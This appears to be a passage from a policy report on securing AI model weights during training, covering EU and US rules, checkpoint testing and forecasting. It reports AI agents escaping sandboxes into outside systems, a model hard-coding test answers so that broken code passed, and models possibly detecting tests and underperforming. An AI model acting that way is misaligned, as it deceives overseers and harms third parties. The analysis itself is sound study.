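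The Commission's powers are also better suited to requirements that begin at release. The Commission can request documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Its most drastic measure is to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market, which is little threat to a company that doesn't plan to release the model. The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

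### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

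Weight theft was one subject of the Commission's security questions to developers. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they prevented humans or AI from stealing a model. The Commission did not name the recipients. It sent separate requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

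By November all the companies had replied, and the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, was analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so it is unclear whether they covered checkpoints from training or only finished models. The distinction matters because every developer with a model already on sale is accountable for that model's security under either reading of the Act.

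Euractiv reports that a company that ignores a first request receives another and then risks a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

#### The sandbox escapes as a test of the law

The dispute about timing became practical when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and made formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers objected that the Act does not apply to models still in testing.

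A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court battles over the law. But the interpretation is narrow about what happens before an escape, which is in tension with Virkkunen's position, reported in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), that the rules cover a model's lifecycle.

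If the official's test were applied to theft, a developer could leave its checkpoints poorly protected for months, and the Act would apply only after the damage, once a stolen copy affected the European market. A foreign intelligence service that used the copy quietly at home might never cause an effect that anyone in Europe could trace. Victims of escaped agents at least notice the intrusion. Even so, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

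The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both, possibly that month or in January. Its unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

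If the Commission pursues that theory and a court upholds it, the same reasoning could apply to weak protection of weights during training, because Article 55 lists risk assessment and cybersecurity together. If the Commission loses, the lifecycle language will have little effect on models that have not gone on sale.

### Reporting on training runs under the 2023 US order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a very powerful "dual-use foundation model". Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The 50,000-chip cluster in the example would pass that lower threshold in under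 an hour and a half. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biology.

A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training, physically and digitally, against sophisticated threats. It also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. These requirements explicitly covered weight security, and they applied early because intending to develop a model was enough to trigger them.

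However, the order required no particular level of protection, so a company with poor security complied as long as it reported this truthfully. Officials would at least have learned about the weakness in time to press for improvements, which they cannot do under a law that requires information only at release. Reporting also costs much less than building SL4.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence and punish people who wilfully refuse. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered training planned for the next six months. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Republicans had criticised the order as a burden on innovation.

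### Guidance, bills and a voluntary accord

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on the misuse of dual-use models. One of the guidance's objectives is to manage the risk of model theft. It recommends that developers consider this risk before they develop a model, when they can still postpone the training run or improve their security first. This approach is closer to a forecast trigger than to a compute threshold, because the developer has to estimate what a thief could do with the model.

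In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and a bipartisan group of four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to address extreme risks from frontier models through cybersecurity standards for developers and a review before deployment. The standards could have protected weights during development, but the review would have come too late to do so. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

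The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would apply its main sanction at release. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and could not deploy a system without doing so. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The programme could reveal weak security if officials asked about it, but a company that kept its model in-house would not violate the ban on deployment.

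Congress took a narrower approach in the defence authorisation act for 2026. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as theft and insider threats, and to write them into contracts. A contract can require protection well before a product is delivered, and the government can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't meet the standards. But these requirements apply only to companies that want to sell to the Pentagon, and to the technology covered by the contract.

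Soares reports that after the Hugging Face attack, other US lawmakers proposed that developers have a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a dangerous model. A kill switch could stop the developer's own copy but not a stolen one.

In late September 2026, Trump called AI company leaders to the White House after OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence there. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and an auditor might examine how a company guards its checkpoints only if the company's controls cover them.

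| Instrument | Trigger | Duty relevant to weights | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification: the developer knows the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Security: start of pretraining or sale in the EU, depending on the reading | Notify the Commission; provide adequate cybersecurity | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's lifecycle, with measures in stages | Set a Security Goal and meet it | None of its own, because it is voluntary |
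| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developing or intending to develop a model above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biology | Report on protection of training and weights | Penalties under the Defense Production Act |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Before development | Consider and manage the risk of theft | None |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) | Development of a frontier model, then deployment | Meet cybersecurity standards; undergo review | Never took effect |
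| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deployment of a system above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal testing | At least $1 million a day |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 | A Pentagon contract | Follow the department's security standards | Contract remedies |
| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls and an outside audit | None |

Because there is no general federal duty, the state laws matter more, and so does the proposal in Congress to bring them under federal control. If Congress displaced the laws of California, New York and Illinois without an equivalent rule, large developers would lose their main American legal duty to publish a plan for securing unreleased weights. Congress could instead revive the 2023 reporting duty and add a minimum security standard. Companies have already seen the reporting duty, and the standard would give officials something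 to enforce before a model is finished.

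## Knowing which threshold applies while a model is still training

Even if a rule requires protection from the first day of training, someone must still decide how strong that protection should be, which depends on what the unfinished model can do or will soon be able to do. Developers judge this by testing checkpoints. They choose a checkpoint, give it basic fine-tuning, elicit its abilities, compare the results with a threshold, and forecast how much the model will improve before the next test. They can make mistakes at every step, and most of these mistakes make the model look less dangerous than it is.

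### Choosing what to test

Developers who schedule tests by effective compute, as Anthropic did with its fourfold interval, have to measure it during the run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave the model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, as an example measure. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data from fields closer to the dangers, such as coding and science, though it called this an open research question. The newer measure suits security better, because an average over all kinds of text can hide a jump in one dangerous skill.

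A developer also has to decide which version of the model to test. In early 2025, Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet: an early one with minimal fine-tuning, two helpful-only versions, two release candidates and the final model. Some did better on weapons tests and others on cyberattacks or autonomous work, so the company gave decision-makers the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is the right approach for guarding against theft, since a thief can take any snapshot, including one the company never releases. In 2026, Anthropic also tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, some with safety training and some without.

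Even the earliest snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had received some fine-tuning, so the results provide little information about the weeks of pretraining. For the final model, Anthropic checked that automated scores fell within the range of the earlier snapshots' scores instead of repeating its trials with human participants. This saves time, but it could miss an improvement that appears only when people work with the model.

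An earlier checkpoint can be more capable than the latest one. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a very small model, with 70 million weights, that learned to continue repeated patterns and then partly lost the skill. Its score on one internal measure of the skill fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. If a large model lost a dangerous skill in the same way, the developer would still need to protect the earlier checkpoint that had it.

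### Making an unfinished model usable

A model that has just finished pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. A low test score may therefore mean only that the model doesn't follow instructions. Anthropic's minimum in 2025 was to fine-tune the test version to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. In 2023, Anthropic had also considered giving checkpoints the full fine-tuning of a finished model once the stakes were high enough, because the slow and expensive later stages of training might add abilities that a quickly fine-tuned version lacked.

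*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports experiments on checkpoints from the training of three language models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. Researchers tested each checkpoint on general knowledge and school mathematics, either giving it a few worked examples or fine-tuning it on the task. With fine-tuning, the skill appeared in weaker checkpoints that scored close to chance without it. Fine-tuning the smallest model on more data made the skill appear earlier still.

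What a checkpoint can do depends on how much effort someone puts into it. A developer that spends a day fine-tuning a checkpoint may honestly report that it has no dangerous skill, while a thief who spends a month on the same file might find one. Anthropic's first policy set the tester's budget at 1% of the cost of training, which would be $4 million for a $400 million run. The 2025 policy asked staff to match what a realistic attacker could do. That standard fits the threat better, but it is harder to check whether staff have met it.

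### Drawing out the model's full ability

Refusal training can hide a model's capabilities. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) compares four models on questions about dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 complied with only 10–15% of dangerous requests, about the same as Claude and Gemini, while GPT-4o complied with 50%. For weight security, o1 belonged with GPT-4o, because a thief can remove the refusals, but compliance rates alone would have placed it with the two lower-scoring models.

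Using a helpful-only version solves most of this problem, but testers can still miss abilities if they choose the wrong prompts or tools. When testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic rewrote the prompts after studying the model's failures, gave it tools, and took the best of several attempts. These methods raise the score but don't show how much higher it could go. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could determine the true upper limit of what a model of this kind can do.

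Tests can also be too short. In July 2026 OpenAI found new kinds of failure during internal use of a model built for long tasks. These failures arose because a model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to do something unwanted. An hour-long test would be a poor guide to what a thief could do with such a model in a month.

More worryingly, the model might recognise the test and hold back, scoring below its real ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and gives this as one reason it cannot guarantee that its safety arguments will always hold.

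A test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a small example of the opposite error. Anthropic asked the model to speed up a training program, and it made the program seven times as fast, compared with four times for a human expert. Its further changes then broke some of the checks. Instead of going back to the working version, it wrote code that recognised the test's input size and inserted the expected answers. The program passed but was slower than the earlier version. Anthropic discovered this by reading the record of the run, which takes far longer than reading a score.

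### Comparing the result with the threshold

The thresholds in company policies describe real-world harm, such as significant help in making a biological weapon, but testers can measure only substitutes for it. Anthropic's trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave participants 12 hours across two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of the model without safeguards. Experts from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

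| Participants | Average without the model | Average with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited from outside | 24% | 50% |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% |

Before the trials, Anthropic decided that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate the need for ASL-3, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Both averages fell in between. Anthropic also compared scores with and without the model. A fivefold improvement in a real-world trial would mean significant extra risk, and anything up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. The improvement was about 2.1-fold, but this result depends heavily on how participants scored without the model. If the outside group had averaged 17% without it instead of 24%, the same 50% with it would have been a 2.9-fold improvement, above the acceptable limit.

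One employee scored 91% with the model, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. An average score can obscure how well the most successful user did, and that user may matter most if the weights are stolen.

The other tests were no easier to interpret. The model scored 69.7% on a set of long virology tasks, where less than 50% would have ruled out ASL-3 and more than 80% would have pointed towards it. It passed the human baseline on a separate set of virology questions, and another biology test had become too easy to rule anything out. It scored 23% on programming tasks, clearly below the 50% threshold. Anthropic weighed the results together and concluded that the model was far enough from ASL-3, but saw a substantial probability that the next one would need it.

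This kind of judgement takes time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear almost weekly. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to work out which side they are on. Testing is therefore slowest when an exposed checkpoint is most likely to be dangerous.

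Results can also be wrong. Anthropic (2025) published incorrect numbers for one coding test in the system card for Opus 4 and did not correct them until 5 August, more than two months later. A similar error in a weapons test could delay protection for as long.

### Forecasting the next stretch of training

Staff test a saved checkpoint, but training usually continues while they work, so the developer needs to forecast the model's capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, explains that developers can extrapolate a curve to predict a model's overall loss before training, but cannot reliably use the same curve to predict individual skills, which may appear suddenly.

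*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* represents this with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards. Above a certain loss, E, the model only guesses. Below it, accuracy rises steadily:

accuracy = chance + slope × (E − loss), when loss is below E

Suppose chance is 25%, the score starts to rise once loss falls below E = 1.9, and the slope is 200 percentage points per unit of loss. The model then scores 25% at a loss of 1.95, 35% at 1.85 and 55% at 1.75. A developer who tests it at 2.05, 2.00 and 1.95 gets 25% every time and sees no sign of the coming improvement, even if they have predicted the loss perfectly. The paper's method is to fine-tune the early checkpoints with different amounts of data, measure how far this moves E, and use the pattern to estimate where the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

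Another approach is to look inside the model for a mechanism that forms before the skill does. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tests this on the ability to copy repeated sequences, which depends on a simpler mechanism that keeps track of the previous word. Researchers measured both in five series of public checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million weights. They compared the internal signal with the best possible alarm based on loss, which they set with hindsight. The internal signal came earlier in four of the five series, by one to eight checkpoints, and never came after the skill had appeared. Further tests extended this to seven series from three families of models, and the simpler mechanism came first in all seven.

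This is encouraging, but the largest models have trillions of weights, thousands of times as many. The researchers also knew which mechanism to look for. Nobody has identified an equivalent early sign for designing a virus, a skill that probably depends on many mechanisms. Two runs that use the same method may also develop skills at different times. Most runs develop in similar stages, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites research from 2025 in which some differed substantially.

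#### When the training method changes

Developers can also forecast from the test scores of earlier models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes methods that reduce many benchmark scores to a few underlying skills, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to predicting the performance of the best models than that of average ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much it would help an attacker. The weights would come from trials with older models, so the developer would not have to wait months for a new trial. The weights would differ by subject, because the benchmarks that predict biological risk may not predict skill in cyberattacks.

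All these methods assume that new models improve in roughly the same way as old ones, which was not true in early 2025. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a method in which judges compare pairs of models' answers to estimate which model is more capable. When applied to earlier periods, each time with only the previous period's models as a reference, the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A security team would most need an accurate forecast during a jump in ability like this one.

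Developers train models to reason like this with reinforcement learning after pretraining has ended, so a policy that counts only pretraining compute would miss the gain. Anthropic informally estimated in 2025 that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, slightly more than the 2.8-fold gain from better pretraining algorithms. The gain varies by subject. Graders found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode often did not improve its answers about biological weapons, so a forecast based on mathematics scores would have overestimated the model's progress on that subject.

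After testing Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Anthropic staff informally estimated a 30% chance that the model would pass at least one of the warning tests for weapons after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. Such estimates are useful for planning, but if a 30% forecast automatically stopped a training run, forecasters would be under pressure to give a lower number.

The best and simplest example of a useful forecast is Anthropic's decision, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to prepare stronger protections for its next, most advanced model without waiting to find out whether it needed them. The company wanted the protections ready in advance and expected to have to improve them through use. That model, Opus 4, proved too capable for Anthropic to rule out that it had reached the threshold. But Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, made more modest gains and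 did not come close to the threshold, so a rule covering the whole generation would have raised a false alarm for it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin

In 2023 Anthropic tried to allow for forecasting errors with a fixed safety margin. It aimed to design its tests so that a model would fail them at one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. The margin had to be larger than the fourfold gap in effective compute between tests, because a model that barely passed one test could have up to four times as much by the next. The remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) would let training continue while staff worked on the results.

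The calculation is simple, but the company could not tell whether a particular test gave a sixfold margin. Staff would have needed to know how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, which is what they were trying to predict. A test labeled "6x" could therefore have been far too easy or far too hard.

Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024. It explained that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to say precisely how large the margin should be, and that specific methods could quickly go out of date. Staff would instead argue case by case that the model was far enough from the threshold, with some allowance for improvements a thief might make to a stolen copy in the months after the test.

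Anthropic was right that the number suggested more precision than it had. But not knowing the correct margin is a reason to leave a large one, and the new rule did not say how large. An outsider could have asked for the evidence behind a claimed sixfold margin, but it is harder to challenge a statement that a model is "sufficiently" far from a threshold. In 2026 Anthropic became even less specific, writing that it could not say in detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold.

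### A worked example

A hypothetical run shows how much exposure these problems can cause. One unit is the effective compute of the developer's last fully tested model. The new run adds 16 units evenly over 120 days. The developer tests the model at 4 units and again at 16, and each set of results takes 30 days. It releases the model on day 210. The example assumes that protection starts on the day it is triggered, which is optimistic given how long the strongest measures take to build.

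The two tests fall on days 30 and 120, so the results arrive on days 60 and 150. The day on which the model becomes dangerous depends on the threshold:

day = threshold ÷ 16 × 120

If the threshold is at 3 units, the model crosses it on day 22.5. The first test detects this, and protection starts on day 60, after 37.5 days of exposure. If the duty began only at release, the weights would be exposed for 187.5 days.

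If the threshold is 8 units, the model crosses it on day 60. The first test correctly finds no danger on day 30, but its results arrive on day 60, when they are no longer true. The second test detects the danger, and protection starts on day 150. The weights are exposed for 90 days under the testing rule and 150 days under a release rule.

Protection from the first day leaves no exposure in either case. It starts 22.5 days earlier than the developer needs it in the first case and 60 days earlier in the second.

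If the threshold is at 20 units, pretraining never reaches it, and both tests correctly show that the model is safe. But a post-training gain worth 1.25 times the effective compute would raise the model from 16 units to 20. At Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, that gain would take about 74 days, so the model would become dangerous around day 194 without either test detecting it. Since reinforcement learning can add ability in bursts, this could happen much earlier.

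### What each remedy costs in false alarms

A developer can reduce this exposure in several ways, each shown in the table for the same run. The row for inconclusive results assumes that a test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from one with half the effective compute.

| Rule | Days exposed, threshold at 3 units | At 8 units | At 20 units, after post-training | Harmless runs it would protect |
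|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect at release | 187.5 | 150 | 16 | None before release |
| Test at 4 and 16 units | 37.5 | 90 | Not detected | Only those with a mistaken test result |
| Add a sixfold margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | Those with a threshold between 16 and 96 units |
| Test at every doubling | 37.5 | 30 | Not detected | Only those with a mistaken result, but from more tests |
| Treat inconclusive results as crossed | 37.5 | 0 | 0 | Those with a threshold between 16 and 32 units |
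| Protect every run above a set size | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every harmless run above that size |

#### A safety margin

With a sixfold margin, the alarm for a threshold of 8 units sounds at 1.33 units. The first test result is already above that level, so protection starts on day 60, just in time. For a threshold of 3 units, the alarm sounds at 0.5 units, which the developer's previous model had passed, so protection is in place before the run begins.

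The margin can still be too small. If the threshold is just above 6 units, the previous model does not quite trigger the alarm. The new model crosses the threshold on about day 45, and the results of its first test arrive 15 days later. To be safe at this pace, the developer needs an eightfold margin. This combines a factor of four for the gap between tests with a factor of two because compute doubles while staff analyse the results. Alternatively, the developer can stop training while it waits.

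The drawback is that the alarm sounds for many models that never become dangerous. In the example, it sounds even if the true threshold is 96 units, six times the most the run will reach. A developer might then pay for strong protection through several generations of harmless models.

#### More frequent tests

Testing at every doubling of effective compute, which Anthropic suggested in 2023 for higher safety levels, cuts the exposure from 90 days to 30 when the threshold is at 8 units. It makes no difference when the threshold is at 3 units, because the extra test at 2 units comes too early to find anything. No schedule can bring the exposure below the 30 days it takes to get results, unless a test triggers a warning before the model reaches the threshold.

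Faster results help as much as extra tests. If results took a week, testing at every doubling would leave the weights exposed for 14.5 days with a threshold of 3 units and 7 days with a threshold of 8. This is a reason to use quick automated tests during the run, followed by slower ones when a quick test raises an alarm. But the quick tests will be less accurate, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, two tests give a 9.75% chance of at least one false alarm and four give 18.5%.

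#### Treating doubt as danger

Anthropic, with Opus 4, and OpenAI, with its preliminary finding on Astra, both acted before they had proof that the model had crossed a threshold. A rule of acting before proof works like a safety margin whose size depends on the quality of the tests. Developers with more precise tests raise fewer false alarms, so the rule gives companies a reason to improve their tests.

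It also gives them a reason to accept weaker evidence that a danger has been ruled out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 69.7% on the virology tasks was inconclusive by Anthropic's definition. If one inconclusive result had been enough, the model would have needed ASL-3. Anthropic relied on the other evidence, which was defensible, but two careful teams could have reached different conclusions from the same results.

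A false alarm under this rule can be temporary. Anthropic reserved the right to switch off the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that a model did not need them. Until it is corrected, though, a false alarm can seriously disrupt work. If OpenAI's preliminary finding on Astra had been wrong, for example, the company would have paused much of its work on the model unnecessarily.

As models outgrow the older tests, more of them will probably fall into the doubtful category. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*. Those protections address misuse by customers rather than theft of the weights, but the reasoning is the same. If nobody can rule out the danger for any new frontier model, this rule protects all of them,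 though only after the first test.

#### Protecting every large run

A size rule avoids the problems of testing, and its result is the same before the run as after it. OpenAI adopted a similar default for monitoring in August 2026. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of the new model's own test results. The default assumes that the next model will be at least as capable as the previous one, and a developer could make the same cautious assumption for weight security.

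The cost depends mostly on how many large runs turn out to be harmless. Suppose strong protection costs $200,000 a day, and exposed weights have a 2% chance of being stolen each year. In the example with a threshold of 8 units, the testing rule starts protection on day 150, so starting on day 0 costs an extra $30 million. That removes 90 days of exposure, which carry about a 0.49% chance of theft. The earlier start is worthwhile if a theft would do more than about $6.1 billion of harm.

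If only one run in ten becomes dangerous, the developer also pays $42 million to protect each of the nine harmless ones until release, which raises the total to $408 million. The harm from a theft would then have to exceed about $83 billion to justify the rule. That is still less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic and OpenAI use to define a catastrophe, so the rule can make sense even when nine alarms out of ten are false.

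At ten times the daily cost, the break-even point rises to about $830 billion, and the argument becomes much weaker. A size rule is therefore easiest to justify for protection that a company can afford to apply to every large run, such as encrypted checkpoints and a short list of people with access. For the most expensive levels, the developer needs better evidence that a particular run will be dangerous. Anthropic has suggested a compromise for automated AI research, which is to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding versions of the final protections. A false alarm at the first of these thresholds would cost relatively little, and the developer would have some protection while it worked out whether the model needed more.
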